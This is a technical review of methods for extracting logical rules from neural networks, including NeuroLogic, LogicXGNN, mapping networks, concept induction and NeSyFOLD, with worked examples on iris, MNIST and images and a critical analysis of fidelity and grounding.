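Once the thresholds are set, each input produces a truth pattern, which is a record of which predicates it satisfies. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, and describes in more detail how to turn these patterns into rules. For each class, the program takes the training inputs that the network classified correctly and fills in a table with one row per input and one column per predicate, writing 1 for true and 0 for false. Each row is a clause. For predicates F, G and H, the row "1, 0, 1" means F ∧ ¬G ∧ H. Joining the distinct rows with OR gives a DNF rule for the class.

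Here is an invented case with 400 inputs, 100 of which the network assigns to class 1:

| F | G | H | Inputs in class 1 | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 60 | 0 |
| True | True | False | 25 | 0 |
| True | False | True | 12 | 3 |
| True | False | False | 3 | 27 |
| False | True | False | 0 | 40 |
| False | False | True | 0 | 50 |
| False | False | False | 0 | 180 |

Four patterns occur in class 1, so the full rule has four clauses:

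$$(F \wedge G \wedge H) \vee (F \wedge G \wedge \neg H) \vee (F \wedge \neg G \wedge H) \vee (F \wedge \neg G \wedge \neg H)$$

Every clause contains F, and together they allow all combinations of G and H, so the rule reduces to "F is true". It covers all of class 1 but also 30 other inputs, so its fidelity is 370/400, or 92.5%. The last clause accounts for 27 of those 30 wrong inputs and covers only 3 correct ones.

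A decision tree sees both groups of inputs and can avoid this. It first tests F, then G, and then H if G is false. The two paths that end in class 1 give a shorter rule:

$$(F \wedge G) \vee (F \wedge \neg G \wedge H)$$

This rule accepts 97 of the 100 inputs in class 1 and only 3 others, which gives a fidelity of 98.5%. If we limit the tree to two tests in a row, only F ∧ G remains, with a fidelity of 96.25%. *LogicXGNN* uses tree depth in this way to control how complex the rules become. The tree can drop clauses that fit only a few unusual inputs, and the resulting rule then gives different answers from the full rule on some inputs.

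The two kinds of rule also treat unfamiliar inputs differently. No input in the table has F false and both G and H true. A program that looks up recorded patterns finds no match for such an input and can't classify it, which at least alerts the user. The tree classifies it as "not class 1" because F is false, without checking G or H, and gives no sign that the combination is missing from the table. An engineer could use the tree to classify inputs and the list of recorded patterns to detect unfamiliar ones.

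### Two versions of NeuroLogic

NeuroLogic has two quite different versions. Geng and colleagues published the first in January 2025 as *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* and a revised version in October 2025 with the method's name in the title.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the search starts | Class-specific neurons, found by comparing the neural activation patterns (NAPs) of all classes | All neurons in one chosen layer |
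| How it selects neurons | Highest average contribution to a class-specific neuron | Highest purity for the class |
| When it sets thresholds | After selecting the neurons | While ranking the neurons |
| How it simplifies the rules | Merges similar patterns or removes unusual ones | Shortens them with a decision tree |

The October version is simpler. It doesn't use NAPs or trace contributions through the weights, so it can use any layer of a network. Geng and colleagues point out that it also avoids the computationally intensive layer-by-layer substitution of older methods. Every class gets its own predicates, including classes like Versicolor that have no class-specific neurons.

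Ranking by purity solves only one of the two problems from the previous section. In the example with four neurons, Constant had the highest contribution although it carried no information about the input. Its purity is 1, so it now comes last. But Unused still ties with Copy 1 and Copy 2 at a purity of 2, even though it has no effect on the network's answer.

The October version keeps the top $k$ neurons for each class, even if none of them separates the class well. In the language model, the average purity was about 1.1 in the first layer and 1.8 in the last. Five predicates per class were often enough, and adding more made the rules less accurate in the first two layers, where the extra predicates were mostly noise.

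The website of ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, lists the October version of NeuroLogic by Geng and colleagues, but it was probably a workshop paper. On a University of Toronto page, Xujie Si, who supervised the research, names two papers accepted at the conference, including *LogicXGNN* but not NeuroLogic. Geng's February CV (Geng, 2026) includes neither version of NeuroLogic.

### Rules for three species of iris

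The January version includes an example small enough to follow from start to finish, a network with two hidden layers of 12 neurons that sorts irises into three species. Geng and colleagues trained it on 120 flowers and tested it on 30.

The class-specific neurons are in the second layer, and the neurons that contribute most to them are in the first. For Virginica, those first-layer neurons are 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patterns for Setosa use neurons 3, 4, 10 and 11. Each of these eight neurons gets a threshold and becomes a predicate. For example, P5 means that the activation of neuron 5 reaches its threshold.

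The table shows which patterns occurred and how many flowers of each species produced them, with test flowers in parentheses. "Only" means that the rest of the eight predicates are false.

| Rule for | Pattern | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | P3, P4, P10 and P11 true | 39 (10) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Setosa | P3, P10 and P11 true, P4 false | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
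| Versicolor | All eight false | 0 (0) | 29 (5) | 0 (0) |
| Versicolor | Only P5 true | 0 (0) | 8 (2) | 0 (0) |
| Versicolor | Only P5 and P6 true | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Versicolor | Only P9 true | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Virginica | P5, P6, P8 and P9 true | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 38 (9) |
| Virginica | P5, P6 and P9 true, P8 false | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (2) |

(The pattern "only P5 and P6" corrects what seems to be a missing NOT in the paper. The printed version requires at least one of the other six predicates to be true. All the Virginica flowers would then satisfy it as well, but the paper counts none.)

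Geng and colleagues merge these eight patterns into three rules:

- IF P5, P6 and P9 are true THEN Virginica
- IF P3, P10 and P11 are true THEN Setosa
- IF P3, P4, P8, P10 and P11 are all false THEN Versicolor

The first two mergers don't change which flowers match. The two Virginica patterns differ only in P8, so a flower with P5, P6 and P9 true matches one of them whether P8 is true or false. The same is true of P4 in the Setosa patterns.

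The Versicolor rule has no positive condition because Versicolor had no class-specific neurons, so the method never looked for neurons that respond to it. All the predicates belong to the other two species. A flower is classified as Versicolor if it does not look like a Setosa or, judging by P8, a Virginica. This works well as long as every input is one of the three species. A flower of a fourth species that left all eight predicates false would also be classified as Versicolor, with no feature of the flower given as a reason.

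Merging the Versicolor patterns does change the rule. The observed patterns contain four combinations of P5, P6 and P9, but the merged rule leaves out these predicates and so allows all eight combinations. One of the four additions causes a conflict. Consider a flower with these values:

- P5, P6 and P9 are true.
- P3, P4, P8, P10 and P11 are false.

The Virginica rule requires only that the first three predicates be true, and the Versicolor rule requires only that the other five be false. An input that meets both conditions gets a different answer from each rule, and nothing in the rules determines which answer to use.

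Such flowers may well be in the data. The last row of the table has one training flower and two test flowers with P5, P6 and P9 true and P8 false. The table doesn't give their values for the Setosa predicates, but if those are all false, as expected for a Virginica, these three of the 150 flowers satisfy both rules. Checking the Virginica rule first or adding "NOT (P5 AND P6 AND P9)" to the Versicolor rule would fix the conflict.

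The rules also don't cover every case. Of the 256 possible combinations of the eight predicates, 62 satisfy exactly one rule, 5 satisfy two, and 189 satisfy none. For instance, no rule covers a flower for which only P8 is true. Many of the uncovered combinations may never occur, but the dataset is too small to rule them out.

According to Geng and colleagues, the rules and the network have identical confusion matrices, which are tables of how many inputs of each true class receive each answer. Going by the pattern table, both are therefore right on 118 of the 120 training flowers and 29 of the 30 test flowers. They could still disagree on individual flowers. Both label two Versicolor training flowers as Virginica, but if these are a different two for each, the rules and the network disagree on four flowers, and the fidelity on the training data is 116/120, or 96.7%.

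A very simple rule can also do well on this task. If no Setosa flower makes P9 true, then P9 is true for all 39 Virginica training flowers and only 3 of the 81 others, so its purity is 1 + 78/81, or about 1.96. The single condition "P9 is true" would then pick out Virginica with three training errors, compared with two for the merged rule. Geng and colleagues also report 96.67% accuracy for an ordinary decision tree learned from the flower measurements and 95.83% for their own rules restated in those measurements, a difference of one flower in 120.

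### Over a thousand clauses per digit

Geng and colleagues then applied the January version to the MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. They computed the NAPs at δ = 0.95 and found an average of about nine class-specific neurons per digit in the second hidden layer, but only one for the digit 8. They took the top ten contributors to each class-specific neuron. Many of these lists overlapped, so there were only 18.2 predicates per digit on average.

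Geng and colleagues ran all the training images through the network and recorded the truth patterns. Some patterns had very few true predicates and seemed to come from unusual or misclassified images. For the digit 0, ten patterns had fewer than three true predicates, and only 32 images matched them. They removed all such patterns, which left an average of 1,636.5 clauses per digit.

The rules assign an image to a digit only if both of these conditions hold:

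1. The image matches a clause for that digit.
2. It matches no clause for any other digit.

Otherwise, the program abstains and reports any clauses that matched, so a person can look at the image. It also abstains when an image's pattern wasn't in the training data for any digit, because such an image matches no clauses.

| | Rules | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 91.32% | 99.09% |
| Test images | 89.38% | 97.64% |

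The paper also gives a second training accuracy for the rules, 97.52% on all 60,000 images, when it compares NeuroLogic with DeepRED. It doesn't explain how this fits with the 91.32%. The test accuracy is therefore the safer figure to use. (The comparison itself is loose, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. DeepRED's published accuracy of 99.60% comes from a two-class task with 12,056 images and a network with 15 hidden neurons. When they tried to run DeepRED on the larger network, it aborted every time.)

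On 10,000 test images, the rules fail to give the correct answer 1,062 times, compared with 236 times for the network. These counts imply that the rules' fidelity, the share of test images on which they match the network, is between 87.0% and 91.7% if an abstention counts as a disagreement.

Geng and colleagues argue that abstaining is much safer than always answering, as the network does. Whether it is safer here depends on how many of the 1,062 failures were abstentions rather than wrong answers, which the accuracy doesn't show. If the rules abstained on 1,000 images and were wrong on 62, 99.3% of their answers would be right. With 200 abstentions and 862 wrong answers, only 91.2% would be right, well below the network's accuracy.

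Most failures probably occur because an image matches the clauses of more than one digit, not because its pattern is unseen. The program recorded the pattern of every training image, so unseen patterns can't explain why the rules fail on 8.68% of those images. The patterns that Geng and colleagues removed must account for some of these failures, but probably less than half. The failure rate is only about two percentage points higher on test images, which can have unseen patterns. A digit's clauses refer only to that digit's own predicates, so an oddly written 4 can also match one of the roughly 1,636 clauses for a 9. Every unusual training image that adds a clause makes such conflicts more likely.

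The number of clauses also makes the rules hard to use as a global explanation. There are about 6,000 training images per digit, so each clause covers fewer than four images on average, and the rule is closer to a list of those images than to a general description of the digit. If each clause gives the state of all 18 or so predicates, the rule for one digit contains around 30,000 conditions.

A single clause is more useful. When the rules classify an image, the matching clause shows which predicates were true, and a reader can ignore the other clauses. But this explanation is local, and Geng and colleagues set out to find global ones. The clauses also still refer to neurons. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng and colleagues warn that explanations can appear faithful but be unreliable if researchers measure fidelity only on concepts that nobody can interpret.

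In the October version's language model, a decision tree shortened clauses from 15 predicates to about five on average. The last layer needed between 20 and 38 clauses per class. That experiment used a different kind of network and had four classes instead of MNIST's ten, so it isn't a direct test of what the tree would do for MNIST.

### The comparison with older methods

Geng and colleagues compared the October version with ECLAIRE, CGXPLAIN and C5.0. C5.0 learned rules from only the network's inputs and outputs. They used four of the tasks on which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had tested ECLAIRE, with hidden layers of the same sizes. They ran each method on five random splits of the data, with the settings its developers recommend.

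The tasks differ in how much a high score means. The last column shows how accurate a rule would be if it ignored the input and always gave the more common answer:

| Task | Examples | Inputs | Share of the rarer class | Always giving the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 | 10 | About 50% | About 50% |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 1,980 | 1,000 | 24% | 76% |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 1,694 | 1,004 | 8.7% | 91.3% |
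| Gamma rays | 19,020 | 10 | 35% | 65% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that NeuroLogic outperforms the other rule-based methods because it better balances readability, running time and agreement with the network (fidelity). Someone who cares about only one of the three may prefer another method. CGXPLAIN, for example, had already reached 91% to 95% fidelity on three of these tasks with fewer than eight rules each, which leaves little room for shorter or more faithful rule sets.

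The tissue type task is a poor way to tell the methods apart. In the earlier experiments, ECLAIRE, CGXPLAIN and C5.0 all had a fidelity between 89% and 90% on it. If the network predicts the rarer type about as often as it occurs, a rule that always predicts the common type would match the network about 91% of the time, a higher fidelity than any of the three methods.

Geng and colleagues found that the ECLAIRE paper seems to underestimate the average length of its clauses, so they used CGXPLAIN's way of counting for every method. The rule lengths in the ECLAIRE paper are therefore not comparable with theirs.

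In this benchmark, NeuroLogic took its predicates from the last hidden layer and used C5.0, which was also one of its competitors, to restate them in terms of the inputs. C5.0 alone did badly on XOR in the earlier experiments because neither relevant input is informative without the other, but the hidden predicates can make the problem easier. Suppose a hidden neuron reaches its threshold only when the first input is high and the second is low. Half of the inputs with a high first value satisfy this predicate and none of those with a low one do, so C5.0 can find the first condition and then the second. A second neuron that responds to the opposite case would complete the rule. If a single neuron responded to both cases, however, its predicate would be XOR itself, and C5.0 would have the same difficulty as before.

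## How is a hidden predicate stated in terms of the input?

The rule "IF P3, P10 and P11 are true THEN Setosa" works well on the irises in the previous section, but it doesn't help a botanist, who can't tell by looking at a flower whether a neuron reaches its threshold. Stating the predicates in terms of petals, pixels or other things people recognize solves this problem, but usually makes the rule somewhat less accurate.

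### Half-spaces

The iris predicates belong to neurons in the first hidden layer, which receive the flower measurements directly. For any threshold $t$ above zero, "the activation is at least $t$" therefore means exactly

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b \ge t$$

ReLU changes only negative sums, so it makes no difference here. The inputs that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. An AND of several such predicates describes the region where their half-spaces overlap.

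The exact translation of the Setosa rule has three inequalities with four weights each. On MNIST, a predicate has 784 weights, one per pixel, and a clause with 18 predicates has 14,112. The largest weights alone can be misleading, because a large weight has no effect if its pixel is blank in every image.

In later layers, a predicate's region can bend or split into several pieces, as we saw with layer patterns, so it usually isn't a half-space.

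### Boxes

Ranges are easier to read than weighted sums. A rule such as "petal length from 1 to 2 and petal width from 0 to 1" describes a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the January version of NeuroLogic, Geng and colleagues look for boxes inside the half-spaces by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. In a typical setup, the edges of the box can take any value, and each training input has a variable that is 1 if the box contains it and 0 otherwise. The solver then looks for the box within the half-spaces that contains the most inputs of the class.

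A box lies inside a half-space if all its corners do. A box over $d$ features has $2^d$ corners, which is 16 for the four iris measurements, about a million for 20 features, and about $10^{236}$ for the pixels of an MNIST image. Geng and colleagues therefore relax the program, which means loosening its conditions to make it easier to solve. In general, relaxing a program can produce a box that extends outside the half-spaces.

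For a single half-space, it is actually enough to check the worst corner. This corner has the lowest value of every feature with a positive weight and the highest value of every feature with a negative one. If feature $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the condition is

$$\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i + b \ge t$$

Every point in the box with $x_1$ from 1 to 3 and $x_2$ from 0 to 1 satisfies the predicate $2x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$, because the left side is smallest at the corner (1, 1), where it equals 1. The box also leaves out many inputs that satisfy the predicate, such as (2, 2). A box inside a half-space is therefore a sufficient condition, but it can miss a large part of what the neuron responds to.

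For Setosa, Geng and colleagues found a box that covers the full range of the training data for every measurement except petal length. They dropped the other measurements, which left a very short rule:

IF petal length ≤ −0.743 THEN Setosa

The length is in standardized units, meaning standard deviations above or below the average. In the iris dataset, −0.743 corresponds to 2.45 cm. The rule for Virginica needs two boxes. It requires a petal to be at least 4.95 cm long if it is up to 1.75 cm wide, and at least 4.75 cm long if it is wider. The boxes form a staircase that approximates a slanted boundary.

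These cutoffs probably reflect the flowers more than the network. The longest Setosa petal in the dataset is 1.9 cm and the shortest petal of the other species is 3.0 cm, so 2.45 cm is exactly halfway between them. An ordinary decision tree would use the same cutoff. The network's own boundary could be elsewhere in the gap, and we couldn't tell from the training flowers.

The translation also lowers accuracy slightly. The rules about measurements misclassify three more of the 120 training flowers than the rules about neurons do.

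### Trees and program synthesis

The October version of NeuroLogic treats grounding as a learning problem, so it also works for neurons in later layers. For each predicate $p_j$, the program collects inputs that make it true and inputs that make it false, then searches for a formula $\phi$ that separates them. Geng and colleagues call this program synthesis. The formula can compare a single feature with a threshold, as a decision tree does, but it can also use weighted sums or nonlinear functions and combine conditions with AND, OR and NOT. The program minimizes

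$$L_{\text{cls}}(\phi; D^{(j)}) + \lambda\,\Omega(\phi)$$

Here $D^{(j)}$ is the set of examples, $L_{\text{cls}}$ measures how badly the formula predicts whether the predicate is true, $\Omega$ measures the formula's complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to complexity. Suppose a formula with one condition is wrong on 6% of the examples and one with four conditions is wrong on 2%. If complexity is the number of conditions and $\lambda$ is 0.01, their totals are 0.07 and 0.06, so the longer formula is chosen because its total is lower. If $\lambda$ is 0.02, the totals are 0.08 and 0.10, so the shorter one is chosen.

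Geng and colleagues' definition of the example set $D^{(j)}$ includes only inputs from the predicate's own class. This is a problem because the predicate is meant to tell the classes apart, and nothing constrains what the formula does on inputs from other classes.

The XOR neuron from the previous section, which reaches its threshold only when the first input is high and the second is low, shows what can go wrong:

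| First input | Second input | Class | Predicate | In the examples for class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 1 | True | Yes |
| Low | High | 1 | False | Yes |
| High | High | 0 | False | No |
| Low | Low | 0 | False | No |

On the two rows from class 1, "the first input is high" predicts the predicate perfectly, so the program does not add a second condition. But this formula is also true in the third row, where the neuron is below its threshold.

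This problem is worst for the best predicates. The earlier predicate with a purity of 1.8 was true for 90 of the 100 inputs in its class and 30 of the 300 others. The formula "always true" is about as simple as a formula can be, and it is right on 90% of the examples, which all come from that class. Its purity over all 400 inputs is only 1. If a predicate is true for its whole class, the examples contain no false cases, and "always true" gets a perfect score. Including inputs from the other classes would fix this.

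It isn't clear whether the benchmark experiments had this problem. The grounded rules matched the network on 90.3% of XOR inputs and had 10.8 clauses on average. That would be hard to achieve if most groundings were as poor as the one above, so the actual program may have used inputs from all classes. On the other three tasks, fidelity was between 90.8% and 92.7% with six clauses or fewer.

### Whole-digit templates

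For MNIST, Geng and colleagues arrange the 784 weights of a first-layer neuron in a 28 × 28 grid and view them as an image. Many of these images look like blurry digits. Two resemble a 1, one leaning left and the other right. Another shows the upper half of a 5, and a fourth shows the lower half.

This suggests a simple way to ground a predicate:

1. Mark the positions of the neuron's high weights. These form the template.
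2. Mark the pixels of the image that have high values.
3. Count the positions that both have marked.
4. Treat the predicate as true if the count is above a threshold.

This rule is easy to understand, but it discards much of what the neuron computes, including the effect of negative weights. Suppose a neuron has no bias, a threshold of 5, and weights of 4, 3 and −5 on three pixels. The template contains the first two pixels, and the rule requires ink on both. An image with ink on all three pixels matches the template, but the neuron's sum is only 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, which is below the threshold. Similarly, a template for 0 could match an 8, because ink in the middle of the digit doesn't count against the match.

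The accuracy falls with each step of the translation:

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 99.09% | 97.64% |
| Rules about neurons | 91.32% | 89.38% |
| Rules about neurons, with templates | 83.44% (images not specified) | |

Turning the network into rules lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Replacing the predicates with templates lowers it by another 6 to 8 points, depending on which images the final accuracy figure refers to. The final model fails on about one image in six.

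Small errors in grounding matter because a clause combines many predicates. If each of 18 templates agreed with its neuron on 99% of images and their errors were independent, all 18 would be right on only 83% of images. With 95% agreement, that figure would fall to 40%. An error does no harm if the altered pattern matches another clause for the same digit, but it can also make the image match a clause for the wrong digit or no clause at all.

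### Reading named concepts from activations

Another approach starts with concepts people already use and looks for them in the activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, tested this on drawings of trains. They trained three networks, each to recognize one type of train (A, B or C). The networks begin with convolutional layers, but the method uses activations only from the fully connected part at the end.

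For each concept, such as "has a freight wagon", a small extra network called a mapping network learns to predict from these activations whether the concept applies to the image. The original network stays unchanged. The mapping network has either a single neuron or three small layers, and its training used 800 labeled images, plus 200 for validation.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also looked for the smallest set of activations from which they could read each concept. Their program goes through the layers from the output backward, repeatedly drops the least useful 20% of activations, and keeps the smallest set that gives the best accuracy. These are some of the results:

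| Concept | Network for | All activations | Accuracy | Selected activations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | Type A | 10,480 | 99.4% | 2 | 99.4% |
| War train | Type A | 10,480 | 97.2% | 4 | 99.3% |
| Has a freight wagon | Type A | 10,480 | 93.7% | 453 | 92.6% |
| Has a freight wagon | Type B | 10,464 | 96.8% | 2,374 | 96.3% |

A predicate about one neuron might approximate "empty train", but probably not "has a freight wagon" in the network for type B. The search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set, so some of the 2,374 activations may be unnecessary.

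Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, used mapping networks to build complete rules. Fulde (2023), in a review that is also titled *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, describes the procedure:

1. Label 800 images with 11 concepts and train a mapping network for each.
2. Discard every concept whose mapping network is less than 90% accurate.
3. Run the original network and the mapping networks on 3,000 images.
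4. Use a program for inductive reasoning to find a short definition of each train type in terms of the remaining concepts.

For type A, the result was "war train OR empty train", and for type C, "mixed train OR rural train". Both agree with the definitions that the dataset's creators used to label the images. Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the fidelity for different sets of concepts:

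| Concepts available | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 11 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Kinds of train only | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Descriptions of wagons only | 94.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Five chosen at random (one example) | 50.2% | 92.5% | 76.8% |

In the last row, the program defined type A as "every train" because none of the five concepts helped. Over 20 random sets, fidelity averaged 72.6%. Researchers can therefore treat a low score as a sign that their vocabulary lacks something important.

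The high scores are less informative because the networks are about 99% accurate, so a correct definition copied from the dataset's documentation would match them almost perfectly, no matter how they reach their answers. Some of the concepts also nearly contain the answer, since a train is type A exactly when it is a war train or an empty train.

Ferreira and colleagues' best evidence comes from an experiment in which they added four traffic signals to the images. Whenever one of the two top signals was on, so was at least one of the two bottom signals, and vice versa. A network trained to detect whether any signal was on could therefore get every answer right using only the top signals or only the bottom ones. The researchers trained 50 such networks. When they built rules from the image labels, they got "bottom left OR bottom right" every time. When they built rules from the activations,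 using mapping networks, they got a rule about the top signals for 22% of the networks, a rule about the bottom signals for 42%, and other combinations for 36%. The activations thus let them detect differences between the networks that they couldn't detect from the labels.

Being able to read a concept from a network's activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite could tell from the activations of the network for type C whether a train was long, although "long train" isn't part of that type's definition. They attribute this to the data, in which most type C trains are long. They also caution that their explanations are plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its answer, not necessarily how it did. They later propose a more direct test in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, which is to change what a network perceives about a concept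 and observe how its behavior changes.

Fulde doubts that the method would work as well outside these artificial images. Experts have to choose the concepts and label examples of each, which becomes a lot of work for a network that recognizes thousands of things. Lower accuracy on realistic images would also reduce the fidelity of the rules. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the mapping networks correlated strongly with the fidelity of the rules (r = 0.82).

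### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Other researchers try to label individual neurons. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) did this for neurons in a fully connected layer of an image classifier. Concept induction takes images that activate a neuron, images that don't, and background knowledge about how concepts relate. It searches for the description that comes closest to fitting every image in the first set and none in the second. The researchers then check the proposed label on new images.

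Some neurons get one clear label, such as "building", but others don't. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), which applied the method to 1,370 images, the label for neuron 49 was "footboard AND chain". A botanist or a doctor would struggle to use a rule with conditions like this.

If a neuron responds to either of two unrelated objects, its label needs an OR, because an AND describes only images that contain both. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) searches combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. It scores each combination by dividing the number of cases where the combination is true and the neuron is active by the number where at least one of these holds. Suppose a neuron is on for 40 of 50 boat pictures, 40 of 50 bridge pictures and nothing else. "Boat" scores 40/90, or 0.44, while "boat OR bridge" scores 80/100, or 0.80. Longer formulas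 can fit better, but the number of candidates grows quickly with length, and so does the chance that one fits by luck.

The meaning of a predicate also depends on its threshold. If a neuron has an activation of about 3 for boats and 6 for bridges, a threshold of 2 gives "boat OR bridge" and a threshold of 5 gives "bridge". A label for the neuron therefore may not fit the predicate. Concept induction makes this mismatch more likely because it compares images that activate a neuron strongly with images that activate it weakly, while the threshold in a rule may fall in between.

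Neurons that each have several meanings can still be useful together. If one neuron responds to boats or bridges and another to boats or trains, a picture that activates both probably shows a boat, though it could show a train on a bridge. Researchers who label each neuron separately may miss that the pair detects boats, but a mapping network that takes both as input can learn to use the combination.

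However, even a combination of neurons doesn't always identify a property reliably. *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a fruit classifier in which three active neurons together imply that the fruit is orange with a confidence of only about 0.54. A rule that used these three neurons as its condition for "orange" would be wrong almost half the times it applied.

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) points out that these labels identify the objects a neuron responds to, but not the visual properties that activate it. A neuron accurately labeled "building" might respond to straight edges, rows of windows or gray walls. A user could not tell which from the rule "IF building THEN city", and so could not predict whether the neuron would also respond to a gray cliff by mistake.

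## Why are fully connected networks harder to interpret than convolutional or attention-based ones?

Fully connected networks are usually said to be harder to interpret because they have no built-in layout. A convolutional network processes an image in small patches and preserves the position of each patch, and an attention-based network assigns weights to individual words. A fully connected network mixes all of its inputs from the first layer on, which makes its neurons harder to label. But this doesn't always make the extracted rules less accurate, and on small tables of data, fully connected networks are among the easiest to analyze.

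### The order of the inputs makes no difference

A fully connected layer that connects the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 256 neurons has 784 × 256 = 200,704 weights, excluding biases, and uses each one once per image.

A convolutional layer instead slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. A layer with 32 filters of size 3 × 3 has 288 weights. Each filter fits into the image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so the layer performs 194,688 multiplications, almost as many as the fully connected layer. But a person has to interpret only 288 weights instead of 200,704, and understanding one filter explains what it does at all 676 positions.

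A fully connected layer also has no information about which pixels are neighbors. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, each digit looks like static to a person. But if we rearrange the weights to match, every activation stays the same, because a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

Training doesn't depend on the order of the pixels either. The starting weights are drawn at random in the same way for every pixel, and standard training adjusts each weight according to its own pixel and the error at its neuron. A fully connected network therefore learns the shuffled digits as well as the original ones, apart from random differences in the starting weights. A convolutional network would normally do worse on the shuffled digits, because each filter would cover nine unrelated pixels.

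A fully connected network can still learn the layout from the data, as the digit templates in the previous section show. But those templates are recognizable only because Geng and colleagues arranged the weights in a 28 × 28 grid. In the shuffled order, the same weights would look like noise.

### What convolutions add

The 676 outputs of one filter form a grid, called a map, that we can lay over the image. If a filter responds to vertical strokes, its map shows where the strokes are. A neuron in a fully connected layer produces a single number that doesn't correspond to a position in the image.

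The weights in convolutional networks also become unreadable beyond the early layers. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, for example, each filter combines 512 feature maps from the layer before and has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. Researchers therefore mostly interpret the feature maps instead of the weights.

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, extracted rules from VGG-16 in this way:

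1. Run the network on the training images and reduce each map in the last convolutional layer to one number, its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values).
2. Set a threshold for each filter at 0.6 times its average norm plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. Each filter becomes a predicate that is true above the threshold.
3. Use a rule-learning program to predict the class from these predicates. The program writes general rules with exceptions.
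4. Label each predicate. For the ten images with the highest norms, compare the active part of the map with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in the image.

A resulting rule might classify a room as a bathroom if it has a bathtub and no bed, unless an exception applies. The fourth step depends on the maps, and a fully connected layer has nothing comparable. However, the first step discards the positions. A map with the values 3 and 4 and zeros elsewhere has a norm of 5 wherever those values are, so the rules can refer to a bathtub but not to its location.

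These are the results for networks trained in the usual way:

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Different predicates | Conditions in all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 16 | 28 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 84% | 85% | 28 | 49 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 64% | 67% | 56 | 131 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 42% | 46% | 84 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 206 | 418 |

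When the network sorts photos into ten kinds of room, the rules disagree with it more often than they agree. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more classes involve more filters, so converting the filters' outputs to true-or-false values loses more information. The number of classes can't be the only cause, since the rules match the network much more often on 43 kinds of traffic sign. The researchers suspect that the room photos have fewer distinct edges, which makes it harder for the filters to learn good representations.

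Retraining the networks with a method that ties each class to a few strongly active filters reduced the number of predicates for ten rooms from 84 to 36 and raised fidelity slightly, to 49%. The rules then describe the retrained network, not the original one, as with pruning in the older NeuroRule method.

### Dogs and garbage trucks

The January version of NeuroLogic includes an experiment on ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photos into 1,000 classes. Its last convolutional layer outputs 2,048 maps. The network averages each map into one number, and a single fully connected layer uses these numbers to compute a score for each class.

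For each class, Geng and colleagues selected the 15 numbers that contributed most to the score and turned them into predicates. This gave an average of 236 clauses per class. The rules were right on 71.27% of the images, compared with 76.13% for the network.

To find out what a predicate responds to, they masked regions of the image and checked whether the predicate became false. Two predicates depended on a dog's nose, one on the area around the nostrils and the other on the area just above. Another responded to both ears. With such labels, they wrote two rules:

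- IF nose AND ears AND legs THEN English springer
- IF tires AND truck body AND truck head THEN garbage truck

The first rule holds for all 892 springer images they considered, and the second for 779 of 904 garbage trucks (86%). These figures don't show how many other images satisfy the rules. This is a serious gap because ResNet-50 distinguishes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and nearly all have a nose, ears and legs. Either the predicates respond to something more specific than their labels suggest, or the first rule also applies to many other dogs.

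The label for predicate 1196 is also doubtful, because Geng and colleagues first describe it as responding to a garbage truck's surroundings, such as the road and roadside buildings, and later as responding to the truck's body. If the first description is right, the truck rule depends partly on the background, much like the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow.

The ResNet-50 rules replace only the final fully connected layer and refer only to its inputs, so they don't explain how the convolutions turn pixels into a number that responds to noses. *NeSyFOLD* has the same limitation, since its rules begin after the last convolutional layer. In both cases, the maps make the predicates easier to label, but the rules describe only what the network does with the finished maps.

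### What attention weights show

Attention lets a network combine information from different words. For each word, an attention head compares that word with the others and gives each a score $s_i$. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average a set of numbers $v_i$ computed from the words:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

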